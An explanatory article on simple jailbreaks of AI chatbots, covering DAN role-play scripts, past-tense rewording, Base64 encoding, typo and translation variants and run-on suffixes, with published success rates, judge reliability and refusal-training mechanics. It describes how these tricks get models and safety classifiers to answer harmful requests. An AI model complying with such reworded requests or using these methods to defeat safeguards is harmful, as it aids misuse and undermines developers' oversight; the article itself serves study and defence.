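# Simple workarounds that defeat AI safety filters: broken grammar, rephrasing and other low-skill jailbreaks

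## How chatbots learn to refuse and how a bypass is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. A model trained on much of the public internet can help someone bake a cake, but it can also give some help with making a poison or a computer virus. Developers therefore train their models to decline harmful requests, and many add a separate program that screens the conversation. Safeguards of both kinds are commonly called safety filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

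People began sharing jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Many need no technical skill. Users have got around refusals by asking the model to play a character, putting the question in the past tense, misspelling it or switching to another language. A workaround counts as simple here if someone can use it through an ordinary chat window without code, special expertise or access to the model's internals.

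Some famous attacks fail that test. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a program that uses the model's parameters to search for a suffix, which is text added to the end of a request to change how the model responds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also searched for suffixes by computer in 2025, using scores from inside open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). That search isn't simple either, although the run-on sentences that made the study known are easy to type. Best-of-N resends a request with random changes to its characters until one version gets through. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) allowed it up to 10,000 tries per request, too many to type by hand. Attacks such as PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, also need code. Misspelling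 or rewording a request by hand a few times still counts as simple.

### How refusal training works

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a longer word, or a comma. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

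Only the differences between logits affect how likely each word is to come next. If "Sorry" has a logit two points higher than "Sure", it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come next. If their logits are equal, the two words are equally likely.

A model trained only on raw text has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add this habit in two further stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which writers prepare example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the example replies more probable. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates several replies to the same request, people choose which they prefer, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that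 the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a refusal over instructions for a bomb, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The parts of both stages that teach the model to decline are called refusal training.

So refusal training doesn't install a rule. It changes odds, and it has to share the model with other aims. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In rough form, training tries to maximise

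reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer sets. A refusal that earns some reward can still lose out if it would pull the model too far from how it otherwise writes.

The first few tokens of a chatbot's reply largely determine whether it refuses. Text that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline, and text that begins with a cheerful heading usually goes on to comply. Unit 42 measures this early preference with the refusal–affirmation gap, which is the logit of the top refusal token minus that of the top compliant token at the start of an answer. Developers can't simply make refusal as likely as possible, because a model that refuses too readily also turns away people who ask how to kill a frozen computer process. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

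### Safety classifiers and prompt injection

A safety classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It may stop an exchange even when the chatbot would answer, and the chatbot may refuse a request that the classifier allowed. A jailbreak has to get past whichever of these safeguards are in place, and a trick that defeats one may not work on the other. Reports of a "bypassed safety filter" often don't specify which safeguard was bypassed.

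A classifier that is less capable than the chatbot it guards can miss requests that the chatbot understands. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request in an encoding that the chatbot can read but the classifier can't, so the classifier finds nothing to flag.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though news stories often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user seeks help that the developer has ruled out, whereas in a typical prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or e-mail that an assistant reads for the user, and the model follows it because instructions and data reach it in the same stream of text. The instruction may be to forward a message, a routine task that the assistant has no training to refuse. An attacker can combine the two methods, but better refusal training would do little against an injected request that looks harmless.

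### The "Do Anything Now" scripts

The best-known early jailbreaks were role-play scripts. The user pasted in a long passage that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who had no rules to obey. The user then asked the character the forbidden question without rewording it. Some versions gave the character points and took some away for each refusal. In longer versions, the user claimed to have switched on a special developer mode.

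For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected these scripts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. Most of the people posting jailbreaks were amateurs, with 79% of the 803 accounts doing so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and one Discord user produced 36 scripts in 250 days. Using a script took even less skill than writing one, since anyone could copy it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise came up with such prompts.

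Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the scripts, five from each of the 11 largest families, by combining them with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each combination five times, for 107,250 samples, and tested six models. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average success rate was 69%, and the best script reached 99.8%. GPT-4 did no better. Five scripts exceeded 95% on both models, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

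The averages need some care because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any script. Many questions were about political lobbying or legal and financial advice, which the policy restricted but the model mostly answered anyway (97% of the time for lobbying). The scripts' effect is much clearer for illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the questions without a script, 52% with an average script and 100% with the best one.

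On the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released on November 6, 2023, the scripts' average success rate fell to 10% and the best script's rate fell to 48%. Plain questions got through as often as before. When Shen and colleagues used the failed scripts to ask for the sum of one plus one, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the wording of the scripts.

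It didn't hold up well against rewording. Random typos in 10% of the scripts' words brought the best success rate back up to 86%, and machine translation into Chinese and back brought it to 60%. More typos didn't always help. The average script succeeded 39% of the time with typos in 5% of its words and 28% with typos in 10%. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat the original script. These are past results and not evidence about any current model, but they illustrate a useful pattern in which a trick spreads, the developer blocks its familiar form, and a slight variation gets through.

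Shen and colleagues also tested three external safeguards of the time with the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool, a safety classifier, lowered the average jailbreak success rate by 9 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3 and 2 points. For the single most effective script, OpenAI's tool lowered the success rate by 43 points. Developers have since built much stronger classifiers.

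### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model that declines a question might answer it when told to reply as a fictional character. Most later work on jailbreaks uses their terms.

Competing objectives is a failure in which the training to be helpful or follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse. For example, a developer might train a bookshop's chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, but also to follow customers' instructions about style. A customer then asks for an answer that begins with an enthusiastic yes and then names the murderer. To refuse, the chatbot would have to ignore a harmless instruction about style, which its training discourages. Once the answer has begun with an enthusiastic yes, a refusal is also unlikely to follow.

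Mismatched generalisation is a failure in which a model understands a form of request that its refusal training did not cover. Suppose the bookshop's developer wrote all the refusal examples in English, and a customer asks in Latin who the murderer is. The model understands the question because it learned Latin from the vast body of text it was first trained on. It answers because nothing in its much smaller set of refusal examples resembles the question. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the failure to the sizes of the two training sets, because refusal training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

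Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in safety testing, applied 30 methods to them (including leaving them unchanged), and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer from a model.

| What changes in the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
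|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0% |
| Adds a popular role-play script | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening to the answer | 22% | 0% |
| Rules out the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Puts request and answer into Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination for GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 methods succeeds | 100% | 100% |

With 32 requests, each one changes the success rate by about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences remained when the researchers tested 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. The same combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

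The Claude column shows that training against one type of jailbreak can block it without protecting against others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and every role-play script failed. Claude even refused a harmless control question inside those scripts. Yet it was about as vulnerable to the encoded requests as GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect either company's training data, and they describe their confirmation of the two explanations as indirect. For competing objectives, they ran a decent control experiment. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% when they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and from 25% to zero when they reversed the rules against refusal wording. The particular instruction therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text. For mismatched generalisation, the best evidence comes from the weaker model, GPT-3.5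 Turbo, which mostly couldn't make sense of Base64 and gave a harmful answer only 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and the attack worked ten times as often. The more capable model could understand requests in more forms, but it hadn't learned to refuse harmful requests in all of them.

Wei and colleagues therefore argued that bigger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The two explanations can also overlap. A DAN script exploits competing objectives by giving many instructions and asking for answers in a set format, but if its fictional frame is odd enough, it may also fall outside the refusal examples used in training.

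### Test sets, judges and the number of tries

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a compliant answer within a stated number of tries. The rate depends on which requests they use, who decides what counts as compliance, and how many tries they allow. These choices can differ between papers, so their success rates may not be comparable.

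Most papers take their requests from a public test set. AdvBench, released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, contains 520 harmful instructions, and an attack counts as a success if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry one out. The set is popular but rather repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the prompts ask for instructions for a bomb, so a model with one specific gap can look much worse than it is. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to make attacks comparable, and its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Its requests span several subjects, from cybercrime to misinformation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that some of these requests are embedded in a realistic situation, which raises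 success rates considerably. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives the jailbreaks that researchers submit and ranks attacks and defences on a public leaderboard, so that others can repeat the tests.

A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether each answer counts as compliance. Wei and colleagues judged about 5,500 answers themselves, but most researchers use a program. The crudest programs look for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful bypass. Better ones are language models, either trained for the job, like the judge that comes with HarmBench, or ordinary chat models with written instructions. The model is given the request, the answer and a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is harmful. Its logits give the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and the probability that the answer is harmful is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

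The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate of a jailbreak. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on the same 596 answers, each of which three people had already labelled. HarmBench's judge caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small chat models rarely flagged harmless answers but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. People labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. These figures imply that the measured success rate would have been 53% with HarmBench's judge and 36%, 8% and 3% with the chat models. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, which may partly explain why they missed so many harmful answers, and larger models would probably do better.

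Current practice is better than that but still uneven. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses three automated evaluators together, and they agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples. They rarely raised false alarms, but they missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology, so a low score there may partly reflect missed jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results, with judges close to chance against 6,642 human labels. Its sample contains only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. It therefore tests judges on hard cases, and its results suggest they may also be unreliable for attacks that produce many such cases.

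The measured success rate also depends on how a study counts partly successful answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts them as successes when the verdict must be yes or no. A stricter study would report a lower rate for the same answers.

The number of tries is easier to reason about, because there is a formula. Say a request has a probability p of getting through on each try. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

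1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 20 tries (k = 20) succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. It rises to about 50% after 69 tries and 63% after 100. Each try is as likely to succeed as the first, so the increase comes only from repetition.

Papers on jailbreaks sometimes compare a success rate for one try with a success rate for the best of many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this mistake to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The last row of the table above can't be compared with the rows for single methods for the same reason, since it gives each request 28 chances.

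The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on an average success rate overstates the result. If one of ten requests succeeds on 10% of tries and the other nine never do, the average per try is 1%. After 20 tries of each, the first request has an 88% chance of having succeeded at least once, so the overall rate is about 9%, half of what the formula gives for p = 1%. Real requests do vary in this way. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, the average success rate for one try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the spread between requests grew a lot.

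Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to report a false success. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successes, and its errors are independent, then after 20 tries per request it will report a success on about 18% of requests, even if the model refused every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, where false positives made up a disproportionate share of the reported successes. A high success rate after thousands of tries is weak evidence that a bypass works if no human has checked the answers.

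### Compliance and useful help

Even when the judge is right that the model complied, the answer may be useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The full answers were mostly vague or incoherent, and the one that seemed to explain how to make a bomb contained nothing usable.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and a score that takes usefulness into account:

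score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. To check the score, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. Judges that only checked for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT score and HarmBench's judge were each off by 0.01.

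Most jailbreaks look less effective when measured this way. Of the 37 methods that Souly and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5 out of 1, although an attacker who picked the best method for each request would have scored 0.95. The team then tested whether the jailbreaks themselves made the models less capable. They applied the 37 methods to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse, and separately to harmful questions for a model without refusal training. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce poorer answers.

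Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way to measure the loss. It is hard to grade a recipe for a weapon, and easy to grade a sum. So they made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

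The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak, so it counts only the cases in which the model did answer. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. After the PAIR jailbreak overcame its refusals, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8 correct answers in 100. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. Translation, the one simple workaround among the eight methods, reduced the model's accuracy on the hardest problems by more than 40%.

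PAIR is a difficult case because it also scored among the best methods on StrongREJECT. This is probably because StrongREJECT scores whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Arithmetic answers can be checked, but for most harmful requests neither the judge nor the attacker can easily tell whether an answer is correct.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, but the loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this trend across 28 jailbreaks run on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. Differences in design may matter here. Zhu and colleagues put each question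 into a fixed template and reported the best of ten ways of asking, whereas PAIR writes new material around the question every time.

Much of the performance loss in Zhu and colleagues' tests came from ciphers that the weaker models couldn't decode. Role-play and other plain-language methods lowered the performance of models more capable than Haiku by less than 10%. All five tests used multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary trial on a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. Even so, they advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

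## Putting the request in the past tense

One of the simplest known jailbreaks turns a harmful request into a question about the past. The user asks how people used to do something instead of asking for instructions. The method requires no pasted script or role-play.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering subjects such as malware, fraud and harassment. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the requests, although a person could easily do it by hand. They tried each request 20 times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted it as a success if at least one answer was harmful.

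The main judge, GPT-4, rated each answer from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for full compliance. By its ratings, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests when they were made directly and 88% within 20 past-tense tries. The table gives the results for all ten models, including a future-tense version of the experiment. The last column gives the past-tense results with a different judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B.

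| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
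| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 (research model) | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Llama 3 8B resisted past-tense requests best, but it had the help of a long system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, while the other models ran with their default settings. R2D2 did worst, even though its developers had trained it specifically to resist suffixes found by computer search.

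OpenAI's GPT-4o is also much better at resisting suffixes than past-tense requests. Suffixes that a search program had found on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, as judged by Llama 3. By the same measure, putting requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o, so whatever OpenAI had done about the suffixes gave no protection against a change of tense.

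The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had also put a safety classifier in front of them, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewording therefore helped against the classifier as well as the models themselves.

### How much the tense matters

The jump from 1% to 88% reflects three changes made together. The question is in the past tense, another model has reworded it, and the attacker has 20 tries.

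Retrying is the easiest to separate out. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a chance of only about 10% per try would be enough to reach 88% in 20 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 ≈ 0.88

On GPT-4o, the first past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of requests, so most of the rise came before any retrying. A rather weak trick could also reach 88% through repeated attempts, but 57% is nearly six times the success rate per attempt required by the formula.

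The requests also differed a lot in difficulty. If each had had a 57% chance of succeeding on every try, 92% would have succeeded within three tries and practically all within 20. The measured rate was 88% after 20 tries, and for many of the models the curve began to flatten after about ten. Of the 43 requests that failed on the first try with GPT-4o, 31 succeeded in the next 19 tries and 12 never did. If those 43 were equally hard, which they probably weren't, the success rate was roughly 6.5% per later try, compared with 57% on the first.

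The 12 remaining requests might also have worked with more tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got GPT-4o to answer all 50 requests in a sample from AdvBench when they allowed 100 tries per request, though AdvBench is a different and more repetitive set.

The future-tense results help separate the effect of rewording from that of the past tense, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also reworded those requests and they also got 20 tries. GPT-4o answered 61% of them, so turning a blunt request into a question about what people might do was enough for most of the effect on that model. The past tense added another 27 points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense accounted for nearly all of the effect, with 53% against 5% for the future tense. Because the future-tense figure is so low, retrying alone, or a judge that sometimes mistakes a refusal for compliance, can't explain much of Claude's 53%. The two tenses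 were about equally effective on R2D2, and Llama 3 as judge put the future tense ahead, by 65% to 56%.

The paper's appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is probably a copying mistake, since the two tenses gave such different results, but it means readers can't check how closely the two sets of questions matched apart from tense.

### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

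If refusal training had only lacked examples of past-tense requests, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They took 50 of the 100 requests, produced 394 past-tense versions and paired each with a one-line refusal. They kept the other 50 for testing.

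A model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything, so the training data also included ordinary conversations. There were always 394 refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations varied from about 900 to about 19,000, which changed the refusals' share of the data.

| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success within 20 tries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
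| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to refuse harmful past-tense requests, including ones it hadn't seen in training. The 5% mix stopped every such request in the test, but it also made the model refuse 22% of harmless requests. The 2% mix seems like the better tradeoff, and it compares well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and still let 27% of the harmful ones through.

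The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned anything about harm. A model that had learned to refuse anything beginning with "How did people" would get a perfect score on the past-tense test. The over-refusal test could easily miss this problem, because its 100 harmless requests, though on the same topics as the harmful ones, included no past-tense questions such as "How did people build cathedrals?" The retrained model may also have partly learned to recognise the phrasing of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote both the training and test questions.

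Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, repeated the experiment with less success on four small open-weight models, where the past tense had worked for 28% to 51% of requests. Training on a mix with 30% refusals cut this to between 0% and 8%, but the models then refused 80% to 99% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. The set is hard, as the models had refused 13% to 71% of it before the training, but a model that refuses nearly all such requests isn't very useful.

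The 5% mix, which had been enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, only cut the attack's success rate on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 51% to 47%. It cut the rate on Gemma 2 to zero, but Gemma's score on a general knowledge exam also fell, from 72% to 43%. Developers seem able to train this particular trick away, but the claim that doing so is straightforward is based on one model.

### Do models mistake the requests for history?

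Andriushchenko and Flammarion mainly attribute the weakness to mismatched generalisation, meaning that past-tense requests fall outside the examples used in refusal training. They also suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign than questions about the future. The evidence for this second explanation is mixed, though it is appealing because a person might make the same mistake for that reason.

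The fine-tuning results don't show which explanation is right, because adding refusal examples would work whether the model had never seen past-tense requests or had treated them as questions about history.

Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning offer more direct support. In the successful cases, they often noted that the request might be harmful, then gave its historical framing as the reason to answer. If the summaries are accurate, that framing led the models to answer requests they had already identified as potentially harmful. A summary may not reflect what produced the answer, though, and the other eight models wrote no reasoning to inspect.

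Park and colleagues looked inside the models at attention heads, the small components that pass information between the words of a text. They searched for heads that played a part when a past-tense request succeeded but not when it failed. Switching these heads off lowered the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for heads picked at random. In Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy from the activity of a single head (guessing would give about 50%).

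They conclude that these heads detect the past tense and signal to the rest of the model that the question is historical. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that heads sensitive to tense contribute to the failure, but a head can respond to "did" and "were" without representing anything about history. Most of the successful attacks also still worked when the heads were turned off.

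The future-tense results are the main problem for the history explanation. GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions about what people will do, which nobody could take for historical ones. Many of the past-tense questions were barely historical either, since the examples that guided the rewriting asked about the 2020s or the recent past. The explanation fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet well, since that model resisted the future tense but not the past. It can account for only part of the effect in GPT-4o, and something more general about indirect questions has to explain the rest.

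Andriushchenko and Flammarion also wonder why refusal training often carries over from English to other languages but not from one tense to another. They guess that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to represent tenses differently to tell them apart. However, a model also has to tell French from English to reply in French, so this can't be the whole answer.

### Answers with no practical use

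Some questions about the past deserve an answer, such as a history student's question about how a regime spread its propaganda. This complicates the measurement, because a judge could count a harmless answer as a successful jailbreak.

The study partly guards against this by having the judges compare each answer with the original harmful request, not the reworded question, so an answer of only historical interest ought to fail. How often such answers failed depended on the judge. GPT-4's instructions cover clarity, detail and accuracy, but not whether anyone could act on the answer. Llama 3's instructions require harmful content and specific details that address the request. Past-tense success rates were 17 to 42 points lower for every model when Llama 3 was the judge. Some of that gap may come from the judges themselves rather than their instructions, but it suggests that GPT-4 passed many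 answers that a stricter judge would reject. Even with Llama 3 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 65%, which is a serious failure.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed the problem when they read the o1 models' answers. Some gave general information on how to write a type of article when the original request was for the article itself, and others left out the details of a recipe. The researchers describe many of these answers as less useful to an attacker but don't say how many, and they report no human labels to check the judges against.

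The past tense worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the latter requests contain more telltale words. Another possible reason is that many of them ask the model to write something. When asked how people wrote hateful speeches, a model may describe such speeches without writing one. Requests for know-how lose much less when put in the past tense, because a method that worked last year usually still works.

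Past-tense requests can produce failures that differ widely in how much practical help they give. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published some of the failures. In one, Claude Opus 4 answered a question about past tactics for promoting racism with an outline of segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much of which could appear in a school textbook. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini gave much more practical help, explaining how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors in enough detail for a reader to copy them.

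### Retests on newer models

The original result has held up on GPT-4o. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code and rerun them. Their version of the past-tense test succeeded on 83.9% of requests, compared with 88% in the original. This confirmation is slightly weaker than it looks because the agents could consult the original code, and their first attempt fell more than ten points short, which triggered a round of corrections. A result that was too high would not have triggered one.

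Gemma 2 9B also appears in two studies, but their results differ widely. Park and colleagues followed the original method with the same 100 requests and got 38%, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported 74%. The later study used GPT-4.1 as its judge, which may account for much of the difference.

For models released in 2025, the best evidence is the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, applied about 20 kinds of jailbreak to each, and turned off some of the external safeguards to test the models' own training. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attempts, and of the techniques tried, the past tense worked best on them. It worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better than the Claude models did.

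Leading models still had the weakness a year after the original study, by which time every developer could have read about it. Its size is harder to estimate, because OpenAI gave no success rate for the past tense alone. Its staff also found that the automatic grader made many errors, especially on the Claude models, where it tended to mark a polite change of subject as compliance.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 jailbreaks on ten models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The three techniques that only reword the request, including the past tense, had the lowest average success rate of any type, at 39%. Techniques that disguise the request as code or a structured document averaged 66%. Since most of the ten models date from 2024 or earlier, the 39% average is weak evidence of how well rewording works on GPT-5.1.

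The past tense also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found it more effective than the future tense on three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. There seems to be no published success rate for the past tense alone on the leading chatbots of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have this weakness.

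## Unit 42's finding on run-on sentences

In August 2025, several news sites reported that users could get a chatbot past its safety training with bad grammar, supposedly just by writing one very long sentence without a full stop. The reports trace back to *Logit-Gap Steering*, a Unit 42 paper in which Li and Liu (2025) added short pieces of text to the end of harmful requests and measured how much each one weakened a model's tendency to refuse. Unlike the past-tense method, this one adds a suffix without rewriting the request.

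Grammar is a side issue in the paper, where a computer program chose the suffixes. The run-on sentence is a practical tip in the discussion, which the researchers based on graphs of three small models. The press presented it as the main finding. Slashdot's *One Long Sentence is All It Takes To Make LLMs Misbehave* repeated the technology site The Register's claim that the prompt needs "terrible grammar" and has to be "one massive run-on sentence". Heise's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* suggested leaving out full stops and commas, then turned to prompt injection, a different problem.

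Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research discovers a method to circumvent AI censorship* also includes a partial correction from Billy Hewlett, who directs AI research at Palo Alto Networks. He said the method depends on leaving a sentence unfinished, so that the model never reaches the stopping point where its safety training often acts, and that good or bad grammar isn't really the point. The blog post from the company's Unit 42, *Logit-Gap Steering*, doesn't mention grammar.

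NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a heavily revised version of the paper in 2026. The subtitle changed from "Efficient Short-Path Suffix Jailbreaks for Aligned Large Language Models" to "A Forward-Pass Diagnostic for Alignment Robustness". The revision adds several controls, some of which weaken the 2025 claims.

### The refusal–affirmation gap

Once a model has read a request, it gives every token a logit for the first position in its answer. Li and Liu take the highest logit on a list of refusal words, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and subtract the highest logit on a list of compliant words, such as "Sure":

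gap = highest refusal logit − highest compliant logit

The gap converts directly into odds:

odds of the refusal token against the compliant token = e^gap

A gap of 1.5 gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 for refusal. A gap below zero means the compliant token is more likely. Over 100 requests from AdvBench, the gap averaged 12.7 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (a model with about one billion parameters), or odds of about 330,000 to 1. The average was 4.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B, or about 80 to 1, and 14.3 for Google's Gemma 2B.

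The researchers also compared models from these three families before and after alignment, the stage of training that includes refusal training. The gap was wider after alignment on 97.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests, depending on the family. Refusal training should widen the gap, and it is reassuring that such a simple measurement detects the change.

The odds of 330,000 to 1 apply only to the text that the model has just read. More text changes every logit, so a few ordinary words can overturn even a margin that large. When the only suffix on the requests was a stock agreeable opening, the same Llama model gave on-topic answers to 59% of AdvBench.

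The size of the gap also depends heavily on the word lists. Li and Liu recalculated it with much shorter lists, and again after standardising the spaces before words ("Sure" with a space in front is a different token from "Sure" without one).

| Word lists | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Original lists plus synonyms | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
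| Three words on each list | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Spaces standardised | 0.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

With three words on each list, Llama's average odds change from 330,000 to 1 in favour of refusal to slightly better than even in favour of compliance, even though the model and the requests are the same. This may be partly because the original refusal list includes phrases beginning with "I" and "As". If the software scores a phrase by its first token, "I can help" would count towards refusal.

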